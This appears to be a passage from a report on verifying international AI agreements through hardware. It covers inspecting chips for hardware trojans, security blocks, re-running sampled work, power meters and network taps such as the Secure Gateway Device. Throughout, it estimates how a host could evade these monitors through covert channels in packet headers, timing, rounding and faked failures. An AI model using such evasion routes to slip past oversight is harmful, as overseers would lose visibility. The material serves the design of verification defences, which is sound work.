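### Examining a chip from an untrusted maker

For cases where the inspector trusts neither the designer nor the manufacturer, Baker and colleagues propose delayering a random sample of the chips and comparing the images with the layout the designer disclosed. The laboratory would then have to confirm that this layout matches the disclosed netlist, with nothing added, and someone would have to search the design for backdoors.

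The sampling is easier than for a warhead detector, where a single altered board can be enough to cheat. A host that wants to conceal a large training run needs thousands of altered chips. Suppose it has a million chips and has altered 10,000 of them, or 1 percent. The chance that a random sample of 298 contains at least one is:

1 − 0.99^298 = 95%

At $30,000 per chip, the price Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's older H100, the sample would cost about $9 million, which a state can afford.

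Imaging is the harder part. Baker and colleagues note that modern chips have up to 100 layers, with features measured in nanometres. Puschner and colleagues took 36 hours to image one layer of the largest chip in their study, which had about 1.5 million cells. If a cell in a Rubin GPU has ten transistors on average, the GPU has about 34 billion cells. At the same rate, one microscope would need about 94 years to image one layer. At that study's false alarm rate, the laboratory would also have to investigate about 8 million false alarms per chip, though better analysis of the same images has since reduced the rate.

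Baker and colleagues answer that a laboratory could do much of this work in parallel. It could scan several chips at once, or use many electron beams on the same layer. Some machines that make masks for chip production already write with about 260,000 beams, although reading a chip's circuits takes a different machine. The laboratory could also uncover a different layer in each of 100 copies of the chip.

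Examining each layer on a different copy of the chip works well if every copy has the same hidden function. It works less well if only some chips are altered, because the laboratory may uncover the wrong layer of an altered chip. In the worst case, where the alteration shows in only one layer, the inspector would need about 298 chips for each layer, or nearly 30,000 chips in total, costing about $900 million. Added gates usually change several layers, so the real number should be lower.

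The laboratory can match the layout to the design by either reconstructing the circuit from the images or rerunning the design software. A modern chip project can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, which a state could rent. The software's unpredictable output is a more serious obstacle to rerunning it, but the designer could reduce this unpredictability by recording every setting and random choice the software made.

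An untrusted designer creates two further problems that imaging alone does not solve. The designer normally holds the key that approves new firmware, so it could approve a malicious version after the inspection. Baker and colleagues propose revoking that key. The designer could also understate a chip's speed, which would leave the host with unreported capacity. The inspector could detect a large understatement by comparing the chip with known ones.

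AI should make disclosed designs much easier to understand, as it already has for short programs. It helps less with the physical work. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* points out that removing and imaging the layers of even one chip takes so much time and money that no single organisation can easily collect enough images to train recognition software. Checking the design also remains difficult. According to *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026), mathematical proofs become hard to apply as chips grow, and simulations run slowly.

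The two sides would also need rules for what happens when a laboratory reports an altered chip. The forum post *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* raises the possibility of an examiner making a false accusation when the evidence is already half destroyed. A ruined chip can no longer use its secret key to prove its identity, so the host could claim that it came from somewhere else. The post suggests registering every chip in a batch in advance and mixing in some deliberately altered ones. The examiners would not know which these were, so the test would also measure how good the laboratory is.

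### A small security block and the decoy problem

Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the part of the chip that matters most, such as a block reserved for security functions. This greatly reduces the work. For example, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes blocks that check whether a chip has a valid licence to operate. Ansari says each block has under 40,000 transistors, about nine times as many as a 6502. At the rate used above, a microscope would need about six minutes per layer, plus the time to prepare the chip.

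Such a block could also have a public design. Ansari mentions two open designs that chipmakers could use, OpenTitan and Caliptra. But the block could still be the kind of decoy that Baker and colleagues warn about. It could match its published design exactly and produce correct outputs while the rest of the chip operates independently of it.

To rule this out, the inspector has to follow the block's connections into the rest of the chip. The main processors must not be able to start until the block releases them, they must run the same program that the block checks, and no other circuit should be able to use the signing key. The first two conditions are hard to confirm from images of the block alone, because a second route could begin anywhere on the chip, so the inspector would have to trace every line that can start the processors or supply them with a program.

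A designer could make this easier by giving the processors only one starting line and one source of startup code, both close to the block. The inspector should also scan the permanent memory that holds the first startup program, because malicious firmware could otherwise report itself as genuine. Another approach is to spread many small blocks over the chip, each controlling some essential circuitry, so that the chip works at full speed only if most of them approve. Ansari reports that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but notes that no single protective barrier would surround them.

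Baker and colleagues report that leading AI chips have no block reserved for security. Nvidia's GPUs instead use a processor with broader duties, so adding a block that an inspector could examine this way would require a new chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it would take two to five years to design more secure chips and replace most of those in use. Ansari cites a longer estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread.

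Replacing chips early would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2026 was nearly as much, $115.8 billion, so the industry already spends such sums on new hardware. Including the block in a generation of chips that companies intend to buy anyway would be far cheaper.

### Combining several checks

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of this problem. It examines how an attacker could alter a chip at each stage from design to manufacture, assesses the existing defences, and concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection.

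*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites this conclusion as applying to a highly capable adversary. It lists three of the attacks: malicious design blocks from outside suppliers, changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon, and replacement of a whole piece of silicon inside the package. An update cannot repair any of these once the chip is in use.

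One method is not enough to catch all three attacks. Delayering can reveal a substituted piece of silicon, but it usually misses changes in chemical treatment, and it does not expose a malicious design block if the finished chip matches the design.

Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose sabotage would do the most harm. They also propose neutral organisations to carry out the checks, and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets.

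Some of those data could come from the factory's own measurements. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021) describes a patented method that compares three-dimensional images calculated from the design file with images built from measurements during production. The method does not destroy the chips, so it could cover those that later go into use. But an untrusted factory operates the measuring instruments, so a neutral organisation would need its own instruments or constant access to the factory's.

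Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an article on secure hardware for cryptography, is more optimistic and considers it feasible to build a supply chain that outsiders can verify. But such a supply chain would still require a trustworthy reference design and a trusted party to do the checking, the two things rival states would find hardest to agree on.

How much this matters depends on the standard of proof. Ansari argues that inspectors should aim to make tampering evident, as in international nuclear inspections, because they cannot make it impossible. This standard is reasonable for large-scale cheating, which requires many altered chips and many people. But it gives little assurance if the chip designer is the cheater and has put the same well-hidden flaw in every chip.

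Cankaya and colleagues draw a different lesson from Ilhan's conclusion and propose an external monitor in which neither side has to trust the other's processors, so that fewer chips need to be examined this closely.

### Checking the work on older chips

An inspector who cannot trust the host's chips could repeat a random sample of their work on other chips, which can be much slower because the sample is small. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them, however much work the data centre does.

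Suppose a data centre has 100,000 Rubin GPUs. False records for 0.1 percent of its work would then conceal as much computing as 100 GPUs running all the time. If each check repeats one minute of one GPU's work, the whole sample amounts to:

3,200 minutes = 53 GPU-hours

In a 30-day month, the data centre performs 72 million GPU-hours of work, so the sample is less than a millionth of the total.

An older chip takes longer. NVIDIA rates Blackwell, the previous generation, at 10 petaflops (10 million billion operations per second) for training in a low-precision number format, compared with 35 for Rubin, so Blackwell takes 3.5 times as long. The trade site TechSpot reports that a board with two Rubin GPUs has about 100 times the raw computing power of the DGX-1, an older machine with eight Volta GPUs. That gives one Rubin about 400 times the raw computing power of one Volta, but Rubin's figure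 is for less precise arithmetic, so the real gap is smaller for some work.

The table also includes an imaginary chip a million times slower than Rubin. If speed were proportional to the number of transistors, this chip would have 336,000, about 80 times as many as a 6502.

| Checking chip | Time needed on one chip | Chips needed to finish in 30 days | The same, if each check takes 100 times as long |
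|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 53 hours | 1 | 8 |
| Blackwell | 187 hours | 1 | 26 |
| Volta | 21,000 hours | 30 | 3,000 |
| Simple chip, a million times slower | 53 million hours | 74,000 | 7.4 million |

The last column allows for rounding differences, which make exact comparison difficult. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and a different chip may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits. If the inspector accepts small differences, the host can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues see two ways to get an exact match. The inspector can use the same type of chip with the same software and settings, or write a program that imitates the host's chip, including its rounding. Such a program would run more slowly, and the factor of 100 is only a guess.

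By these estimates, chips that are a few generations old are fast enough. One simple chip, however, would take almost two years to repeat a single minute of Rubin's work. Repeating one second at a time instead would reduce every figure in the table by a factor of 60, bringing the number of simple chips down to about 1,200 without imitation and 123,000 with it. A 6502 is far too slow. Even at a million such operations per second, it would need more than 1,100 years to repeat one second of Rubin's work.

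However, older GPUs are only slightly easier to examine. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, and going back one generation removes less than 40 percent of them. An older chip's advantage is its age, but age protects it less than it protects a 6502, because a general backdoor that gives control of the chip would be useful for many purposes.

Baker and colleagues also suggest that an inspector run the same calculation on devices from different manufacturers. A hidden function in one device would then produce a different answer, unless the manufacturers had coordinated. This works best with the slower, exact imitation, because ordinary programs give slightly different answers on different chips. Even at a hundredfold slowdown, the inspector would need only about 80 Blackwell-class chips from three manufacturers, a small cost compared with that of a data centre with 100,000 GPUs.

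An answer is more credible if checking machines from different suppliers all produce it, but the host's models and data would be on those machines, and any one machine could leak them. The host would therefore insist on controlling everything that leaves the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists data centres that both sides trust among the things states would have to start preparing early.

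## Building monitors for AI data centres

Repeating a sample of the host's work is useful only if the inspector has a complete record to sample from. A rival state has little reason to trust a record that the host's own AI chips produced, so several designers want a separate device to produce it. This could be a network tap, which copies or records the data passing along a cable, or a sensor that measures something physical, such as the power a rack of servers draws.

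Baker and colleagues explain why an AI chip is a poor place for an inspection function. Making its security features stronger can slow the chip, delay its release or force the maker to change suppliers, and one specialist told them that companies are very hard to persuade. A separate device has only one job, so its designers can choose simple parts from suppliers that the inspector trusts. Technicians can add it to a data centre that is already running, and if somebody finds a flaw, the host can replace the device and keep its AI chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper, wants installation to take weeks or months instead of years, and the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent.

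### How both sides could vet the device

An added device can also do harm, since a tap could copy the host's models for a foreign intelligence service. Baker and colleagues combine the precautions described earlier (a shared open design, scans of every device and the dismantling of a random sample) with strict limits on communication. The host would physically restrict how much and what kind of data the device can send, usually by keeping it off the internet. This stops the device from passing secrets to the inspector and prevents the inspector from sending a sabotage command to thousands of devices at once.

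The inspector would want enclosures that reveal tampering, and would regularly examine a random sample of them. Because these visits bring foreign staff into the host's building, Baker and colleagues borrow the nuclear inspection rule that the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times.

Analysing the records requires more powerful computers, which are harder to scan completely. Baker and colleagues suggest putting some of them in a separate building. The inspector would supply, guard and operate the computers, while the host would control the room around them. The host could shield the room against radio signals, search people as they leave and limit what the computers send out. Neither side would have to hand over the computers for a private examination, which would avoid the dispute about who has the device last. The dispute would return when the work is finished because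 the computers would have processed the host's secrets, as happens after a warhead measurement.

### Too much data for a simple processor

A common type of link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. There are eight bits in a byte, so this is:

100 / 8 = 12.5 gigabytes per second

The 6502 in IBX II runs at 1 MHz and handles one byte at a time. To copy a byte, it needs one instruction to read it and another to write it, which together take about eight clock ticks. It can therefore copy about 125,000 bytes per second, and the number of processors needed to keep up with one link is:

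12,500,000,000 / 125,000 = 100,000

Copying the data would take all of these processors' time, leaving none for calculation. Network data travel in packets, small blocks that each carry an address. If the packets are 200 bytes long, the link can carry 62.5 million per second, so a single 6502 would have one clock tick for every 62 packets. An inspector can extend a warhead measurement to suit a slow processor, but a data centre's customers would not accept a similar delay.

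An FPGA is fast enough because it can process many bits at once. A tap's main task is to calculate hashes of the data, like the one that identifies the punched-card template. Cankaya and colleagues cite an FPGA circuit for SHA-3, a standard hash function, that handles about 34 gigabits per second. Three copies are enough for a 100-gigabit link. They would take up about 3 percent of a mid-range FPGA that costs around $4,000.

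Even this small part of an FPGA has too many possible states to test exhaustively. But the hash function is public and always gives the same result for the same data, so anyone who has the data can repeat the calculation on another machine and compare the results without examining the FPGA.

### What a power meter can establish

A power meter produces far less data. If it takes 1,000 readings per second and stores each in two bytes, it produces 2 kilobytes per second. A 1 MHz processor has 1,000 clock ticks for each reading, so the processor could be as simple as those in the warhead prototypes.

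The meter is also easier to test. An inspector can connect it to a heater that draws a known amount of power, or put a second meter from another manufacturer on the same cable. The readings for all the racks should add up to the building's total, apart from cooling and losses. An altered meter could still contain a hidden switch that makes it give false readings, which the host could trigger by varying the servers' load. The second meter would expose the false readings unless somebody had altered it in the same way.

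Baker and colleagues would use such measurements to check whether the host's declared work accounts for all the computing its chips did. If the host was also doing secret work, the declared jobs might seem unnecessarily slow, or the chips might draw more power than those jobs need. The weak point is predicting how much power a job should need. If a data centre has 100,000 AI chips and the prediction is accurate to within 2 percent, the work of 2,000 chips could go unnoticed, however accurate the meter is.

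A meter also can't measure what the chips are using power for. A host could replace a declared job with a secret one that draws the same power, so the inspector still has to repeat some of the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is difficult to identify a chip's task from its power use when the host is a determined state. It would be easier if the host gave the inspector temporary access to its code, because the inspector could then record the power patterns of known tasks. The commentary on a proposed treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says that power, heat and network traffic would give only "some clues".

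Baker and colleagues conclude that external devices suit agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing does not matter. That condition will become harder to meet as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. More sensors would reduce the error, but one per AI chip would mean making and installing millions. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

### Where to put a network tap

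A tap can record what the chips are working on, but its cost and difficulty depend on where it is installed. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* compares the main options.

| Link | What it carries | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre's | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre to the outside world | Requests, answers and commands | Under 0.01% | Hidden messages in ordinary traffic |
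| AI chips to data storage | Training data and saved models | 0.3–0.5% | Dividing the light weakens the signal |
| AI chips to each other | Intermediate results of calculations | 0.2–1.5% | Very high speed, copper cables |

Taps between the chips would give the most direct evidence of what the chips calculate. However, chips in the same rack often communicate over copper, and a tap on a copper cable has to receive the signal and send it on again, which adds a delay. Cankaya expects such taps to take at least a year to reach production and to require help from the companies that make the networking hardware. Taps placed too far from the chips can miss a whole training run. Google connects some of its AI chips in groups of more than 9,000, and a leading model could be trained inside one group without the training data traffic crossing a tap on the group's outer links.

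The links to the outside world are the best place to start, because there are few of them and everything that enters or leaves by cable has to pass through them. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya estimates about 600 gigabits per second of traffic from answering users' requests. Even if the real figure were 100 times higher, about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers (which convert between light and electrical signals) would be enough:

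150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

This is about 0.01 percent of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, a large data centre, so the two sides could afford plenty of spares and samples. An order for 150 mid-range FPGAs is also small enough not to attract attention, unlike an order for AI chips.

Commercial taps already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic, and the German company Infodas sells an FPGA network card approved for NATO secrets. These products are evidence that the hardware is fast and reliable enough. But they are finished instruments designed for owners who trust them, and their firmware and extra functions would present an inspector with the same difficulties as the commercial equipment in NG-AMS.

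### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues propose a monitor for these outer links, called the Secure Gateway Device, that does not need a processor that both sides trust. They first published the design in April 2026. The device has to stop the host from sending out the results of secret work without letting the inspector read the host's data.

Each packet has a header, which contains addresses and other delivery information, and a payload, which contains the message. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so a host could hide data in them. A part of the device called the active warden overwrites these fields. It sets fields with no real purpose to zero. Other fields have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack the connection. If either side alone chose the random values for these fields, it could use them to send hidden messages.

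The two sides therefore make the random numbers jointly, before the packets arrive:

1. Each side's generator picks a number and commits to it, for example by sending a hash of it.
2. Once both have committed, both reveal their numbers, and each side checks that the other's matches the commitment.
3. The device combines the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the two bits are equal and 1 where they differ.

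If the host picks 1010 and the inspector picks 0110, the result is 1100. The result is random if at least one of the two numbers is, and the commitments prevent either side from choosing its number after seeing the other's. A side could still refuse to reveal its number, but the refusal would be obvious. The device prepares a large supply of these numbers so that packets do not have to wait for them, and it uses them in strict order.

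The warden also keeps a table of the original values so that replies reach the right program. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a 10-millisecond delay, which a chatbot's users would hardly notice.

Next, the payloads go to a processor that the inspector relies on. It hashes them in groups of an agreed size and sends only the hashes to the inspector, through a separate optical fibre. The host receives a copy of everything on this fibre and recalculates the hashes from its own data. If the two sets of hashes match, the processor has sent nothing else in digital form.

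The processor could still signal through the timing or brightness of its light. A second re-timing unit, which the host controls, prevents this by converting the light into an electrical signal and back, and sending the hashes on at its own pace. The inspector compares the hashes that enter this unit with those that leave it, to check that the host has not changed any.

| Part | Task | How the two sides check it |
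|---|---|---|
| Number generators | Produce random values | Each side supplies one, and neither controls the combined result |
| Active warden | Overwrites header fields and re-times packets | Both compare its output with the agreed random values |
| Hash processor | Hashes the payloads | The host recalculates the hashes |
| Re-timing unit for hashes | Removes signals in timing and light | The inspector compares its input with its output |
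| Optical splitters | Copy the light to both sides | Both can examine them, since they contain no circuits |

The copies come from passive optical splitters. In the simplest type, the manufacturer melts two glass fibres together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. A splitter has no power supply, memory or program, so it has no place for the usual kind of hidden switch. Cankaya's working paper suggests that an inspector could examine one under a microscope. It also recommends splitters that staff can swap while the system is running, so that either side can demand one for its laboratory without warning.

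Months later, the inspector can pick any hash and ask the host for the data behind it. The host sends the data, and the requests that led to them, to a secure checking facility. The facility checks whether the data produce the same hash and reruns the AI model to see whether it gives the same answer. If the host cannot supply matching data, it fails the check.

The host therefore has to store everything it sends out. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 GPUs working at full speed would require at most 1,260 petabytes of storage per year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. If the device hashed every packet separately, the inspector would need another 200 petabytes to store the hashes. With one hash for every 150 packets, the inspector would need only about 1.3 petabytes.

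Grouping packets also protects the host. If each hash covered a single word fragment, the inspector could hash every possible fragment in advance and look up which one matched. The punched-card template has a similar weakness, which the host counters with random padding. Here, a group of 100 packets has too many possible combinations for the inspector to guess.

### Why the same method does not work for warheads

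Both sides must be able to trust an information barrier for warheads because the inspector cannot repeat its calculation. The secret spectrum exists only inside the device, and the host will not give the inspector a copy. In a data centre, the host already has the data and can check every hash. The inspector can demand the original data later, and the hash prevents the host from changing them in the meantime. Only one side therefore needs to trust each processor, because the other can check its output.

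However, this moves part of the problem to the checking facility. The facility handles the host's secrets and releases only a short result, so it is an information barrier with AI chips inside. It has two advantages over a barrier inside the gateway. It can work slowly, because it handles only a small sample, and it can be in a guarded building instead of on every cable.

### What the design still assumes

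The most important assumption is that the gateway is the only link out of the site. The gateway is useless if the host has an undeclared cable, and a person could carry out a terabyte on a pocket-sized drive. Cankaya and colleagues also mention radio, power lines and heat as possible ways out, and leave the physical monitoring to others. Cankaya's working paper proposes guards or cameras, checks on everyone who enters, and radio and sound sensors that can send only an alarm. This is closer to guarding a nuclear storage building than to designing electronics, and an inspector would have to do it around the clock.

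Each side also needs processors that it trusts. The working paper counts a chip as trustworthy only if the side relying on it made it at home, a standard few countries could meet for fast FPGAs. The optical transceivers are also a problem because they contain complicated signal processors. According to the paper, securing the supply of such processors takes years, even for one country's own security agencies.

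The gateway only makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of the data centre. It does not limit what comes in or prevent the work itself. A trained model is large, but the result of some secret work could be a page of text, only about 24,000 bits, so the inspector also needs evidence of what the chips were doing, such as power readings or taps inside the data centre.

A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of the working paper, objected that both sides would still need a trusted way to track AI chips, because a state could build a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this is very important but considered it mostly a political problem and outside the scope of the design. The objection is correct and applies to every monitor in this section, because inspectors can install monitors only at sites they know about.

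### What has been tested, and what still leaks

The Secure Gateway Device is a design, and Cankaya and colleagues report no hardware demonstration of it. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,600 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Their case for feasibility is that the parts already work separately. FPGA taps, optical splitters and fast hashing are all in commercial use, and researchers at Rice University have built an active warden for 100-gigabit links. That warden was a reprogrammed network switch, and it had to satisfy only one owner. Nobody had built a warden into an FPGA's logic when Cankaya wrote the later working paper. The paper also states that the arrangement of processors checking each other still needs engineering tests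 and deliberate attacks by specialists. For example, it is not clear how a processor that detects a mismatch can raise an alarm that the host cannot block.

Some practical work has begun. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether passive splitters work on the fastest links inside a data centre. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people discussed small demonstrations. The demonstrations could use smart network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or custom FPGAs, which are more secure. A demonstration with the cards could show that the gateway handles traffic correctly, but it would be weaker evidence that an inspector could authenticate the gateway, because these cards usually run a lot of software.

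The largest known leak is in the AI model's answers, which the warden does not alter. The host can hide information in them if the checking facility accepts small rounding differences. Based on earlier research, Cankaya and colleagues put this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the worst case is:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

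At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the site in:

8,000,000,000,000 / 40,000,000 = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days

The calculation assumes that every GPU runs at full speed and that the host controls all the answers, so the real leak would probably be smaller. But even a leak 100 times smaller would not be harmless, because the same model could be copied out in less than eight months.

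The best remedy is to repeat the calculations exactly. To allow this, the host would have to record the software version, the random settings and which requests the chips processed together. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a large model's calculations repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. If exact repetition works throughout a data centre, the inspector can reject any deviation, which nearly eliminates this leak.

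The other leaks that Cankaya and colleagues estimate are much smaller. Faked hardware failures, for example, could carry about 1,000 bits per day. In the earlier research note, Cankaya estimated a total of about 100 bits per second for a well-controlled link. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 2,500 years. The difference between 100 and 40 million bits per second depends largely on how well the facility can repeat the answers, and nobody has measured either figure on a real data centre's traffic.

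### Comparing devices from several suppliers

The checking facility needs fast, programmable computers, so splitters and hashes are not enough to make it trustworthy. Cankaya's working paper proposes equipping it with at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party, each with different hardware, software and supply chains. The systems would check the same data independently, and nothing would leave the facility unless all their results agreed. Several small taps from different suppliers could check each other's hashes in the same way.

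To produce a false pass, the host would have to control all three systems. If it had an independent 10 percent chance of secretly controlling each one, its chance of controlling all three would be 1 in 1,000. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because computers from different companies often contain memory from the same manufacturer or run some of the same code. The two sides would have to trace the suppliers of each part, not just compare brand names.

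There is still little evidence for the method. The working paper cites SAFER PATH, a research design that runs programs on several untrusted processors under the control of a small trusted one. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA, so it did not test whether using different hardware gives any protection. Another project, Verde, obtained identical results from a language model on several types of GPU, but NVIDIA made all the GPUs.

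Rounding differences are an obstacle here too, because the results have to match exactly. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host could convert its programs to run on the inspector's hardware. The alternative is to imitate the host's chips, but one specialist they interviewed estimated that this would be around 10,000 times slower and considered it practical only on a very small scale. The earlier calculation gave 26 Blackwell chips for a slowdown of 100 times, so a slowdown of 10,000 times would require about 2,600. A wealthy state could afford them, but they would make the facility much larger and harder to guard.

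Cankaya also proposes dividing each system into a fast part, which is an ordinary AI chip, and a trusted part, which is a small processor. The processor sends the job to the AI chip but withholds the answer that the host declared, then compares that answer with the chip's result. An altered AI chip therefore cannot simply copy the expected answer. The trusted part only has to manage data and compare results, which a simple FPGA circuit can do. The protection fails if the host's chips and the checking chip contain the same hidden function and produce the same wrong answer, so buying the AI chips from different manufacturers is still useful.

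Requiring agreement also gives each side the power to block a result. A host that expects to fail could make its own system disagree and blame a fault. An inspector's system could leak information one bit at a time by disagreeing on purpose. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate, and to test the equipment long enough to know how often accidental errors occur. A third system can help identify the faulty one, but the working paper does not specify what an investigation would involve, which it treats as partly a political question.
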